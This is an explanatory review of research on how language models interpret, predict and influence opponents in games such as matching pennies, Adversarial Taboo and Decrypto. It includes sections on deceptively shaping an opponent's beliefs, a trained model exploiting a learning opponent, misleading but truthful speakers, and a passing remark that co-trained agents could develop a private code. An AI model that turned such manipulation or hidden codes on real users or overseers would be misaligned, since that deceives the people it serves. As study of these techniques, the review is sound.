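# How language models reason about an opponent: interpreting clues, predicting actions and influencing beliefs

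## Interpreting, predicting and influencing an opponent

Opponent reasoning is the ability to work out what another player knows or wants, anticipate what they will do, and act on those conclusions. People use it in poker, haggling and court. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need it when they bargain, bid or play against an opponent. The opponent can be a person, another language model or a simple program, as long as its choices affect the model's result and its interests conflict at least partly with the model's.

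Wang, Duan and colleagues (April 2026) reported in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, was good at interpreting what an opponent had already revealed but weak at predicting and manipulating what the opponent would do next. They based this on a word game in which o3 did well at guessing a secret word from clues but badly at luring the other player into saying one. They called the first skill reactive and the second proactive. Whether reasoning about an opponent really divides into these two skills, and whether newer models still show the same weakness, depends on exactly what each skill consists of.

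Theory of mind, the broadest term in the field, is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) describes it as a causal model in which perceptions produce beliefs, and beliefs combine with desires to produce actions and feelings. In the paper's running example, Harold wants lunch from a food truck that he saw in the north parking lot this morning, but the truck has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace knows both facts and can predict that Harold will walk north and be disappointed. Harold's belief is a hidden state, which Grace cannot see and has to infer. In a game, the hidden state might be a secret word, a hand of cards, a preference or a strategy.

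### From history to payoff

Play against an opponent over many rounds runs in a loop:

history of play → inference about the hidden state → forecast → choice of action → payoff → new history

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, use nearly the same chain to test language models, but they treat the inference about the opponent's state as something to investigate, because a player can do well without it. The history records what both sides did and earned in the completed rounds. From it, a player may infer a hidden state ("this hider likes box 1"). The forecast is a stated prediction of the opponent's next action, often a probability. A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given that forecast. After both sides move and receive their payoffs, the round is added to the history, which the opponent can also study.

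The first link, from history to hidden state, is reactive because the player only has to work out what existing evidence implies. Choosing an action is proactive. The link from that action to the new history is the easiest to overlook, but it is also proactive because the player can use it to change what the opponent will think. Wang and colleagues count forecasting as proactive because it concerns the future, but it also depends on interpreting the past. A player who misreads the history will usually mispredict too, so a bad forecast does not by itself show whether the interpretation or the prediction failed.

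Many tests of theory of mind in language models ask questions about a character in a fixed story, so they don't cover the full loop of interpreting, predicting and influencing an opponent. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mind Your Theory* that such stories make the need to think about beliefs obvious. In live play, a player must decide whether the opponent is worth modelling as a mind, and how deeply, before inferring what it believes.

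### Hide-and-seek with two boxes

Hide-and-seek with two boxes, which game theorists call matching pennies, is the smallest game that contains the whole loop of interpreting, predicting and influencing an opponent. In each round, the hider puts a coin in box 1 or box 2 and the seeker opens one of them. If the seeker finds the coin, the seeker gets +1 and the hider gets −1. Otherwise the payoffs are reversed.

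Suppose first that the hider puts the coin in box 1 with probability 0.7 in every round, whatever happens. A seeker who always opens box 1 earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 a round on average, while one who always opens box 2 loses 0.4. Copying the hider's frequencies by opening box 1 in 70% of rounds earns only 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.16, because the coin is still more likely to be in box 1 in the rounds when the seeker opens box 2.

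A seeker who chooses by tossing a fair coin earns 0 on average. In this game that is equilibrium play, meaning that if both sides follow it, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium play limits losses against any opponent, so no hider can push this seeker's average below 0. But the seeker also doesn't take advantage of a weak hider. Regret measures the payoff a player loses compared with the best possible play against the same opponent. Here it is 0.4 a round for the coin-tosser and 0.24 for the seeker who copies the hider's frequencies.

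A seeker can beat the biased hider by tallying past rounds, without any insight into anyone's mind, but this is no longer enough once the hider learns. In *Reading wild minds*, an experiment in which primates had to guess which hand held a piece of fruit, the simplest learning opponent tracked how often the animal had chosen each hand and hid the fruit in the one it predicted the animal would not choose. A simpler hider of the same kind, which is easier to calculate with, tosses a coin in most rounds but uses the other box whenever the seeker has opened the same box three times running.

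The seeker who always opens box 1 now loses every round from the fourth onwards. A second seeker has worked out the hider's rule and makes the best choice one round at a time. After opening the same box three times in a row, this seeker switches and is certain to win. In the other rounds the hider tosses a coin, so both boxes are equally good and the seeker may as well toss one too. Streaks of three then occur only by chance, and the seeker gets one certain win in every seven rounds on average, or 0.14 a round.

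A third seeker uses the same knowledge to influence the hider. It opens box 1 three times so that the hider will expect it to continue and move to box 2, and then it opens box 2. After it opens box 2 twice more, completing a new streak, the hider moves back to box 1 and the seeker switches again. The seeker is certain to win every third round, an average of 0.33 per round.

| Seeker's way of playing | Average payoff against the hider with a fixed 0.7 bias | Average payoff against the hider who avoids streaks |
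|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |
| Always opens box 1 | 0.4 | −1 (from round 4) |
| Knows the hider's rule, looks one round ahead | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| Builds a streak, then breaks it | 0 | 0.33 |

Reading, predicting and shaping an opponent are three different skills. Reading means finding the hider's rule in the record of past rounds. Predicting means saying where the coin will probably be this time. Shaping, or influence, means acting so that another party comes to hold a chosen belief or take a chosen action. Researchers tend to call it manipulation when it works by deceiving or exploiting that party, as the false streak does. Wang and colleagues put predicting and manipulating in the same category, "proactive reasoning". In the example, though, the second and third seekers know the same rule and would make the same forecast from any history, yet the third earns more than twice as much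 as the second. Calling a model that plays like the second seeker weak at "proactive reasoning" would hide the fact that it predicts well.

A cleverer hider could anticipate the trick, and a cleverer seeker could anticipate that. The order of reasoning counts these layers of "I think that you think". A hider who only tallies the seeker's choices is at order 0, and a seeker who expects the hider to do this is at order 1. Players at each higher order respond to players at lower orders.

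Thinking of the opponent as a mind helps people modestly in this game. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) analysed 26 people who played sessions of 60 rounds against four programs: one with a fixed 65% bias and three that learned from the player's choices. In some sessions the participants believed they were playing hide-and-seek against other people, and in the rest they believed they were choosing between two slot machines. They got the same information about each round in both versions. On average, they finished 1.79 points ahead (right guesses minus wrong ones) in the social version and 1.28 points behind in the slot-machine version. Their beliefs about the game made no difference against the program with the fixed bias, as one would expect if playing well against it only requires counting its choices.

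### Predicting and shaping need different knowledge

A good predictor can be a poor manipulator, because a correlation is enough to predict what someone will do, but influencing them requires knowing what causes their behavior. Ho and colleagues illustrate this with the food truck. Suppose Harold leaves by the south door only when he thinks the truck is in the south lot. The door he uses is then an excellent predictor of where he is going. But if Grace wants to get him to the truck, urging him to use the south door won't help, because he would still believe the truck was to the north and would turn that way once outside. Telling him to look out of the south window would work, because he would see the truck. Influencing someone also takes more searching than predicting them, since a planner usually wants to bring about something that would otherwise be unlikely and has to compare many possible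 actions to find one that does it.

Research on human play made a similar division well before language models took part. It often uses the inspection game, in which an employee does best by working when the employer inspects and by shirking when the employer does not. *The social brain*, a review of human social cognition, contrasts three ways of learning such a game: repeating whatever has worked, predicting the opponent from their past moves ("fictitious play"), and tracking how one's own moves affect what the opponent does ("influence play"). Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues (2026), in *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, fitted these strategies to the choices of 122 people and found that those who relied more on influence play earned more (a correlation of 0.52). The researchers had designed the computerised employer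 so that influence play would be the best strategy, so the correlation confirms that the game measures the skill but is little evidence of how often the skill helps elsewhere.

A model can also influence an opponent without understanding its mind. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, to play matching pennies against another copy that kept learning. The model being trained, called the shaper, answered with a single symbol and wrote no reasoning. Its opponent updated after every 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only after several of those updates, with its total winnings across all of them as the reward. After training, the shaper earned 0.99 a round out of a possible 1, whereas two ordinary learners playing each other had earned about 0. This is shaping, but the model learned it by trial and error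 over hundreds of training steps against that opponent. Ho and colleagues would class it with habits, such as repeating a turn of phrase because it makes a friend smile. Someone with only one match to mislead an unfamiliar opponent cannot rely on habit, and that is closer to what o3 faced in the word game.

### Why payoff, predictions and beliefs come apart

Who wins a game doesn't reliably measure how well a model interprets, predicts and influences its opponent. The model can fail at each of these separately, and some failures cancel each other out or don't affect the result.

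Xie and colleagues point out that every forecast on the same side of 0.5 gives the same best response in a two-choice game, so a player's payoff can improve while its probabilities stay badly wrong. Against the hider with the 0.7 bias, for example, a seeker whose forecast for box 1 is 0.99 opens that box and gains 0.4 a round on average, while a seeker whose forecast is 0.49 is closer to the truth but opens box 2 and loses 0.4. Luck also affects scores. Best play against this hider averages +4 over ten rounds, but a seeker who tosses a coin will score +4 or better in about one in six ten-round matches. For this reason, Xie and colleagues ran 20 matches of 50 rounds for each main comparison.

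Models can also predict an opponent's move correctly but fail to act on the prediction. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) had open models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. Llama-2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, predicted that move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its own choices were barely better than random. They fell short of the best possible play by 0.97 points a round, compared with 1 point for random choices. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap".

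Models can also score higher without predicting well. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked several models to predict the employer's move in the inspection game before choosing their own. DeepSeek's average payoff rose from 18.0 to 25.1 points a round, although its predictions were no better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 14.2 to 22.4 with predictions that were worse than chance. The most likely explanation is that the instruction made the models less predictable, which helps against an opponent who is looking for patterns, however poor the models' own predictions are. DeepSeek shirked in almost every round without the instruction, which is easy for an adaptive employer to punish, but changed its choice in 39% of rounds when asked to predict first.

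A correct prediction may still rest on a wrong belief about the opponent. A hider might favour box 1 out of laziness, or because they expect the seeker to open box 2. Both explanations currently give the same forecast of 0.7, but their forecasts will differ once the seeker changes behaviour, because only the hider who was anticipating the seeker will move. Xie and colleagues confirmed the general point with their own simulated opponents by constructing pairs of internal states that gave the same probability but updated differently after the next round.

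Finding the step where a model fails therefore requires testing each step separately. Xie and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by telling it the opponent's true belief about what the model would do next. On the same 54 decisions, the share of its choices that matched the best response rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. In a separate set of 24 matches, GPT-5.4 had to infer that belief from the history of play, and its estimates were less accurate than answering "50%" every time would have been. The samples are small and the game has only two moves, but the model had little difficulty acting on a correct belief and considerable difficulty inferring one from past play. This counts against the view that language models are good at interpretation and fail at the proactive part.

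## Two word games that separate giving clues from reading them

The claim that o3 reads an opponent well but manipulates one badly comes from Adversarial Taboo, a two-player conversation game. The attacker knows a secret word and tries to make the defender say it. The defender doesn't know the word and tries to guess it before saying it by accident. A model's results as attacker and as defender reflect different skills, but comparing them is difficult because the two roles may not be equally hard. Decrypto, a board game about getting coded messages past an eavesdropper, also separates the players who give clues from those who read them, and its results include people doing the same task as the models.

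### How Adversarial Taboo works

*Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (Yao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game with a program as judge. The judge gives the attacker a common noun such as "banana". The players then alternate for up to ten turns, starting with the attacker. The judge checks that each message is fluent and relevant, so the defender can't avoid the word by talking nonsense. If the defender says "banana", or a variant such as "bananas", the attacker wins. The defender can guess the word once, at any point, and wins if the guess is correct. If it is wrong, the conversation continues. A defender who hasn't guessed by the end must do so then, and if that guess is wrong, the game is a tie.

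In their example, the attacker asks for a fruit recommendation, hears "apple", and steers the conversation toward bananas. Each step like this also helps the defender guess the word, because a question that makes "banana" the natural answer also makes it the obvious guess. The attacker needs the defender to say the word without wondering why the conversation went there.

Later researchers changed the rules. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) used the game to train models in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, and in their version a defender who guesses wrong loses outright. Wang and colleagues, who tested o3, tell the defender that it can guess only once and "otherwise, he will directly lose the game", which most naturally means that a wrong guess loses there too. In their version the attacker also loses by saying the word.

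| Event | Yao and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender says the word by accident | Attacker wins | Attacker wins | Attacker wins |
| Defender guesses the word | Defender wins | Defender wins | Defender wins |
| Defender guesses wrongly | Play goes on, with no second guess | Attacker wins | Attacker wins |
| Attacker says the word | No rule given | Forbidden | Defender wins |
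| Turns run out | Defender must use any unused guess, otherwise a tie | Tie | Tie |

An attacker can win under the later rules without luring the defender at all, because the defender guessed "mango" too soon. Under the rules that o3 played by, an attacker can lose by making a mistake, even if the defender has worked out nothing.

### People against a program that quoted Reddit

Yao and colleagues tested people only as defenders. The attacker was a crude program that searched a collection of Reddit conversations for posts whose real reply contained the target word, and sent those posts. The defenders, who were native English speakers, played 50 games in each of two settings.

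In one setting, the people thought they were just chatting. The program got them to say the word in 30 of 50 games (60%), and the other 20 were ties because people who don't know there is a word can't guess it. In the other setting, the people knew the rules. The program still won 23 of 50 games (46%), the people won 5 (10%), and 22 (44%) were ties. Knowing about the game probably helped the people, but luck could easily produce a drop from 30 wins to 23 in so few games. The program's 23 wins to 5 against players who knew the rules are more telling.

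The sample games show how this happened. When the target word was "bull", the program kept talking about basketball until its unsuspecting partner, discussing the player Jimmy Butler, mentioned "this Bulls team". When the word was "mile", it talked about car engines to someone who knew the rules. That person wrongly guessed "vehicle", and the game ended in a tie. Under the later rules, the attacker would have won.

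The program had no model of the defender, not even an estimate of how suspicious they were, and it didn't plan how to lead them to the word. It still won almost half of its games against people who were on their guard, so the attacker's win rate is an unreliable measure of manipulative skill.

### What o3's results in the two roles can show

Wang and colleagues had o3 and DeepSeek V3.2 play four games to find out how hard each one was. In Adversarial Taboo, which they call Competitive Taboo, o3 had a "relatively high win rate as the defender" but struggled as the attacker. They attributed its poor attacks to a failure to "anticipate and counter the opponent's defensive strategies". They plotted the win rates in a chart but gave no figures in the text.

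They don't say which model o3 played against. It could have been DeepSeek V3.2, a copy of o3 or some other model, and the choice of opponent can decide the result. In Yao and colleagues' games between simple question-answering programs, one defender, which guessed once it was confident enough, won 59.9% of games against an attacker that asked directly about the target word, but only 26.1% against an attacker that asked about related concepts. Either figure alone could give a misleading impression of how well the defender guesses.

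Even with a known opponent, a gap between results in the two roles is hard to interpret, because one role may be harder. Suppose typical players win 30% of games as attacker and 50% as defender, and tie the other 20%. These numbers, and those in the table, are invented.

| Player (invented figures) | Wins as attacker | Wins as defender | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical player | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
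| Model A | 35% | 60% | 25 points |
| Model B | 20% | 60% | 40 points |

Model A's win rate is 25 points higher as defender than as attacker, but 20 of those points arise because the game favors defenders, and the model is above average in both roles. Model B, by contrast, is a weak attacker. A report that a model "wins often as defender and struggles as attacker" would fit either model, so it would not show this difference.

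Attacking may be the harder role under the rules o3 played by. The game prompt that Wang and colleagues print doesn't require the defender's replies to be relevant or natural, so a defender who suspects a word can use odd phrasing to avoid saying it. In a sample game from their training data, with the target word "one", the attacker asks what number people say first when they start counting. The defender answers that they say "the very first numeral", and a turn later names the word and wins. Few people talk like that, but the rules don't penalise it. However, the penalty for a wrong guess favours the attacker, and only data from other players could settle which effect is larger.

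Ties also make win rates misleading. When Yao and colleagues made their defender program habitually reply with its second-best answer, the attacker's win rate dropped from 70.8% to 55.7%. The defender's own win rate rose only from 26.1% to 28.5%, and most of the attacker's lost wins became ties. So an evasive opponent can make an attacker look much worse without understanding it much better. Win rates also don't show whether the remaining games were ties or losses. Wang and colleagues score a win as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. In another invented example, an attacker that wins 30%, ties 10% and loses 60% averages −0.30 a game. One that wins only 25% but ties 60% and loses 15% is the better player, averaging +0.10.

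The defender's win rate, too, measures more than inference. If a wrong guess loses the game, a defender who is 50% sure of the word gains nothing on average by guessing, because the possible win and loss cancel out. In the original game, the same guess is worth making because a wrong answer only takes away the chance to guess again. Under the stricter rule, a defender therefore needs to judge how sure it is, and a model that infers words well but guesses too early would lose games that a slower one would win.

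A fair test would put several players in each role against the same opponents and count ties, wrong guesses and slips separately. Wang and colleagues did something close to this for the models they trained, pairing them on 1,000 target words and comparing the training methods within each role. But their discussion of Taboo mentions only o3, although DeepSeek V3.2 was an obvious comparison. The sample dialogues in their appendix come from the training data and a small Llama model. They print none of o3's games, so readers can't check whether its attacks were too obvious, too vague, or spoiled by o3 saying the word.

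Another result is weak evidence against the idea that o3 is generally poor at predicting other players. In a cooperative game, a speaker describes an object one feature at a time and has to choose the most informative features for the listener. o3 earned substantially higher rewards than DeepSeek V3.2 in this game, but the speaker and listener share the reward, so good listening may have earned much of it. The Taboo result doesn't show whether o3 is a poor manipulator or an ordinary player in a hard role.

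### Decrypto and the encoder's problem

Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, adapted a commercial board game for three players. An encoder and a decoder form a team and share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4. An interceptor plays against them and never sees the keywords. Each turn has three steps:

1. The encoder draws a code of three different digits, such as 2-3-4, and gives a public hint for each digit.
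2. The decoder and the interceptor each guess the code.
3. Everyone sees the code and both guesses, and the hints go on a public list under their digits.

A wrong guess by the decoder counts as a miscommunication, and a correct guess by the interceptor counts as an interception. The team loses after two miscommunications or two interceptions, and wins if it survives eight turns.

Suppose the keywords are star, jazz, thunder and plane. For the code 2-3-4, the encoder might offer "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". On the first turn, the interceptor can only guess at random among the 24 possible codes, with about a 4% chance of being right. But once the encoder has used both "lightning" and "Zeus" for digit 3, any hint about storms reveals that digit, even if the interceptor never works out that the keyword is "thunder". The encoder therefore has to keep finding hints that relate to the same keyword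 in new ways.

Lupu and colleagues give their own example for these keywords, with the hints "two", "clone" and "AC/DC" and the answer 4-1-3. A geometric plane has two dimensions, programmers can "clone" or "star" a project on GitHub, and AC/DC recorded the song "Thunderstruck". The researchers chose the hints by thinking about what their readers were likely to know, which is the kind of reasoning they want the game to test.

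They also write down what a rational encoder should maximise. Slightly simplified, the value of a set of hints is

β log p + ε log(1 − q)

where p is the chance that someone who knows the keywords and takes the hints literally recovers the code, and q is the chance that the interceptor does. The weights β and ε lie between 0 and 1 and reflect how much a miscommunication or an interception would hurt on this turn. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that obvious hints have p = 0.95 and q = 0.80, while subtler ones have p = 0.80 and q = 0.30. With both weights at 1 and natural logarithms, the obvious hints are worth −1.66 and the subtle ones −0.58, so the encoder should accept a greater risk of confusing its partner. On the eighth turn with no interceptions so far, one interception can't lose the game, so ε is 0. Now the obvious hints are better, at −0.05 against −0.22.

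The quantity q is a forecast about an opponent. Lupu and colleagues derive that even an otherwise perfectly rational encoder runs a needless risk if it gets q wrong. The decoder's reading of the hints also depends on q, since the encoder may have made a hint indirect out of worry about the interceptor. Giving clues therefore depends on prediction much more in Decrypto than in Taboo, where a program can play adequately using old Reddit posts.

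### Were the models good at intercepting, or bad at hinting?

When language models filled all three roles, the interceptor won the vast majority of games. The models were Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), GPT-4o, and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each pairing played three sets of 32 games. Lupu and colleagues conclude that models are much worse at giving hints than at intercepting them.

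Taken alone, that result has the same weakness as the o3 result. Every interception is a success for one model and a failure for another, so games among models can't show whether the interceptors were good, the hints were bad, or the game just favours interceptors. The Decrypto evidence is stronger because people played it as well. Teams of two human novices played ten games against Llama 3.1 70B as interceptor and won four of them. The researchers then replayed these games from their records, either keeping the human hints and using other models as interceptor, or keeping the hints and the interceptor's guesses and using other models as decoder.

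The table gives the results over the ten games, with the models' results averaged over three runs. A game ends after two of either event, so each count can be at most 20. The percentages are shares of the turns played, calculated from the average game length.

| Player | Interceptions of human hints | Human hints misread as decoder | Games won with this decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Not tested | 11 (16%) | 40% |
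| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 14.0 (22%) | 12.7 (19%) | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.0 (24%) | 18.7 (34%) | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 (15%) | 17.3 (33%) | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 10.7 (17%) | 19.7 (44%) | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.3 (12%) | 18.7 (40%) | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3 (9%) | 20.0 (67%) | 0% |
| GloVe word embeddings | 9.0 (14%) | 20.0 (65%) | 0% |
| Word2Vec word embeddings | 8.0 (11%) | 20.0 (74%) | 0% |

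The best interceptor, DeepSeek-R1, cracked only about 24% of the human codes. In a separate experiment where models gave the hints, the interceptor succeeded on about 52% of turns, more than twice the best rate against people. The interceptors in the two experiments may have differed, but the gap suggests that most of the imbalance comes from bad hints. Against the two strongest interceptors, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7, the human hints would have won 20% of the games according to the results table, although Lupu and colleagues give 33% in the text.

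Ten games by one small group of novices is very little data. Llama 3.1 70B made 12 interceptions in the live games but averaged only 8.3 when it saw the same hints again in the replays, which gives some idea of the noise. A difference as large as 24% against 52% is harder to attribute to chance, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

The models' hints were mostly near-synonyms of the keywords. In one game Llama 3.1 8B had already described "house" as "dwelling", "abode", "mansion" and "residence", and "horse" as "steed", "charger" and "mount". The interceptor had one interception and needed only one more. Llama noted the earlier hints, wrote that the new ones should be different, and chose "shelter" and "beast". In another game an encoder's hints for a single keyword were "dark", "night", "shadow", "night", "dark" and "night". Llama 3.1 70B once wrote that its hints should be less obvious, and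 replaced "bee" with "nectar" as a hint for "honey". This made the connection to the keyword a little subtler, but the interceptor never sees the keyword, so what matters is whether a new hint resembles the old ones.

The instructions may have encouraged this. The encoder's prompt contains a worked example with "cap" as a hint for "hat" and "flame" for "fire", and there is no mention of the interceptor in the example's reasoning. People saw the same prompts but evidently didn't copy the example. Lupu and colleagues also tried 625 combinations of prompts with the two Llama models and found that the wording made little difference to how long games lasted. The prompt is therefore unlikely to be the cause, at least for the Llama models, unless all the variants contained similar examples.

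The models were not clearly good at reading hints either. DeepSeek-R1 was the best interceptor but misread its human partner's hints on about a third of turns, twice as often as the human decoders did. Only Claude 3.7 came close to the human decoders. Decoding and intercepting are both reactive skills, but a model's rank in one poorly predicts its rank in the other. The interceptor mainly compares new hints with old ones, while the decoder has to find the link that a particular person saw between a hint and a keyword. That link may be a song or a private association.

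The comparison is a bit unfair to the model decoders. The human encoders wrote their hints for a partner sitting beside them, whose earlier mistakes they had seen. In a replay, the hints don't adapt to the model's mistakes. No people played as interceptor, so there is no human baseline to show whether cracking 24% of human codes is good.

### A winning team that models nobody

GloVe and Word2Vec, the last two rows of the table, are word embeddings. They represent each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Lupu and colleagues built simple players that use these embeddings. For each digit of the code, the encoder takes the 16 nouns closest to that digit's keyword from a list of 5,696, discards any that are closer to another keyword, and picks one of the rest at random, without reusing hints. The decoder matches each hint to the closest keyword.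 The interceptor averages the earlier hints for each digit and looks for the assignment of new hints to digits that best fits those averages.

If the encoder and decoder use the same embedding, the decoder can't be wrong, because the encoder has already discarded every ambiguous hint. Teams with a shared embedding outperformed all the language models in the all-program games. When paired with human encoders, however, the embedding decoders lost all ten games through miscommunication. Most games between a GloVe player and a Word2Vec player also ended in miscommunication when the encoder chose from more than 128 nouns per keyword. The two embeddings can rank words very differently. For example, "oil" is the 50th closest noun to "fire" in GloVe but isn't among the closest thousand in Word2Vec.

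Lupu and colleagues treat the matched teams as a case of perfect theory of mind, since each partner's associations are exactly what the other expects. Calling it a case where theory of mind is unnecessary would be at least as accurate. The encoder doesn't estimate what the interceptor knows or try to mislead it. It does well by choosing varied hints for an identical partner. Decrypto scores are therefore no better than other game scores as direct evidence of theory of mind, and a team of agents trained together could score very high by developing a private code.

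Language models didn't gain the same advantage from playing with copies of themselves, as teams of two identical models communicated no better than mixed teams. In one game with the keywords "mother", "cell", "fort" and "device", Llama 3.1 8B gave "biology" as a hint for "cell", and another copy of the model interpreted it as a hint for "mother". The encoder had the same knowledge and the same four keywords as the decoder, so it could have caught the ambiguity by considering how the decoder might read the hint.

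### What the encoder predicts about the interceptor

A game score doesn't show why the hints were bad, so Lupu and colleagues also asked the players questions during the game. They adapted two classic tests from child psychology.

In the Smarties task, a child sees a closed sweet box, expects sweets, and finds pencils in it. The experimenter then asks what the child had thought was inside, and what another child would think. Someone who answers "pencils" is confusing present knowledge with an earlier or different belief. In Decrypto the hidden keywords take the place of the pencils. On every turn after the first, the researchers asked the interceptor three separate questions:

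- What are the four keywords?
- Now that you have seen the keywords, what did you think they were before?
- Now that you have seen the keywords, what would a second interceptor think they are?

The analysis includes only the turns where the model's first answer was wrong. The second question tests representational change, or recognising that one's own belief has changed. The third tests false belief, or recognising that someone else can believe something untrue. An answer passed the weak version of the test if it differed from the true keywords, and the strong version if it matched the model's answer to the first question.

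Most models did well on the weak versions. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, slightly outperformed Claude 3.7 with extended thinking and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, at its high-effort setting. No model scored above 10% on the strong versions.

Neither version is a very good measure. A model can pass the weak one by changing a single keyword. The strong one is very strict, because the researchers asked each question independently and the model couldn't look up its earlier answers. A child in the Smarties task can remember having expected sweets, but the model had to reproduce four exact words that it had never written in that conversation. The strong criterion is hard to justify for the question about the second interceptor, since another player could reasonably have guessed four different words. A score below 10% shows that the models don't reconstruct their own guesses consistently,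 but it provides little evidence about whether they understand false beliefs.

The perspective-taking test bears more directly on the bad hints. Piaget's original test asks a child what a model of three mountains looks like from another seat. Here, the researchers asked the encoder, after it had given its hints, to predict the interceptor's guess. On nearly every turn, all the models except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that the interceptor would guess the correct code, but the actual interception rate was about 52%. They predicted this even on the first turn, when the interceptor can only guess at random and has a 1-in-24 chance of being right. Changing the prompt to stress that the interceptor did not know the keywords made no difference.

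Llama 3.1 70B was the only model to point out that the interceptor could do no better than guess on the first turn, yet it had the lowest prediction accuracy. This can happen because an encoder that always predicts the true code is right whenever the interceptor succeeds, so it scores about 52% without considering the interceptor at all. An encoder that correctly foresees a failure must still predict which of the 23 wrong codes the interceptor will choose, and will usually miss. Accuracy rewards the mistake that the test is meant to detect, so the share of predicted interceptions is a better measure.

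Lupu and colleagues call the result a double failure. The models didn't take the interceptor's point of view, and they gave hints that they themselves predicted would be intercepted. If an encoder expects its hints to be intercepted, it should choose different ones.

That second charge depends on what the prediction means. It may be a genuine forecast that the encoder ignored, like the correct rock-paper-scissors predictions that Llama-2 70B failed to act on. But the researchers asked for it only after the encoder had chosen its hints, so the encoder may have made no forecast while choosing. When asked, it may have decoded its own hints with the keywords in view and given the result as the interceptor's guess. The first-turn predictions support this explanation, since an interceptor with no history could not sensibly be expected to crack the code. An encoder that reasons this way would predict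 an interception for any clear set of hints, good or bad, so its prediction could not help it choose between them. Giving the hints "anyway" would then not be a separate failure to act.

Making the model use its forecasts would help if it is ignoring good ones, but if it can't set aside what it knows, the forecasts need to improve first. To find out which problem a model has, one could ask the encoder to predict the interceptor's guess for several possible sets of hints before choosing one, then check whether the predictions vary with the real risk and whether the encoder picks the safest set.

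Training on stories about beliefs doesn't seem to be enough to improve a model's play. Lupu and colleagues tested ExploreToM-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained on theory-of-mind stories. It made 4.0 interceptions of human hints, compared with 6.3 for the original model, and as a decoder it survived 2.5 turns on average, compared with 3.0. The difference in interceptions is within the noise, but there is no sign of an improvement. All the Decrypto results here, including this one, are for models from 2024 and early 2025.

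## Inferring hidden information from clues

An interceptor in Decrypto who reads the hint "Zeus" has to work back from the word to the digit behind it. Bayesian inference is the standard mathematical account of this kind of reading. The listener starts with a prior, which is the probability of each hidden state before the clue arrives. Next comes the likelihood, or how probable the clue would be if that state were the true one. Multiplying the two and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the posterior, the listener's beliefs after the clue:

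P(state | clue) ∝ P(clue | state) × P(state)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The arithmetic is easy, but the likelihood is hard to specify because it amounts to a theory of how the other player chooses clues.

### One word, opposite conclusions

Suppose a speaker has one of three objects in mind: a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. The speaker may say one true word out of "blue", "green", "square" and "circle", and says "blue". The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed in 2012, works out what a listener should conclude. The textbook chapter *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework* builds it in three layers:

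- Literal listener: L₀(s | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s) × P(s)
- Speaker: S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])
- Pragmatic listener: L₁(s | u) ∝ S₁(u | s) × P(s)

In these formulas, s is the object, u is the word, and ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if the word is true of the object and 0 otherwise. C(u) is the effort of saying the word, and α sets how strongly the speaker prefers the most useful word. With equal priors, no effort and α = 1, the speaker picks words in proportion to the probability a literal listener would assign to the target.

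A literal listener who hears "blue" assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of the two blue objects. A pragmatic listener also considers what else the speaker could have said. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally informative, so a helpful speaker says "blue" half the time. For the blue circle, "circle" would identify the object uniquely, so the speaker says "blue" 1/3 of the time. The pragmatic listener's posterior probability for the blue square is therefore (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6.

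Now suppose that the speaker wants the listener to guess wrong, but still can't lie. This speaker picks true words in proportion to the chance that a literal listener would miss the target. "Circle" would never mislead a literal listener about the blue circle, so the speaker always says "blue" for it. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" are still equally likely to mislead, so the speaker says each half the time. When the listener hears "blue", the posterior probability of the blue square falls to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3, and the listener should guess the blue circle.

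The two cases have the same word, objects and prior, and differ only in the speaker's aim. The table shows how often each kind of listener would find the target if all three objects are equally likely at the start and the listener always guesses the one that is most likely given the word.

| Listener | Right with a helpful speaker | Right with a misleading speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the speaker is helpful | 78% | 33% |
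| Takes words literally, tosses a coin if two objects fit | 72% | 50% |
| Assumes the speaker is misleading | 67% | 67% |

A suspicious listener loses 11 points if the speaker is helpful, while a trusting listener loses 33 if the speaker is not. The suspicious listener's 67% also holds against any truthful speaker, much as equilibrium play limits losses in hide-and-seek. A listener who is unsure should read "blue" as the square only if the speaker is more than 75% likely to be helpful.

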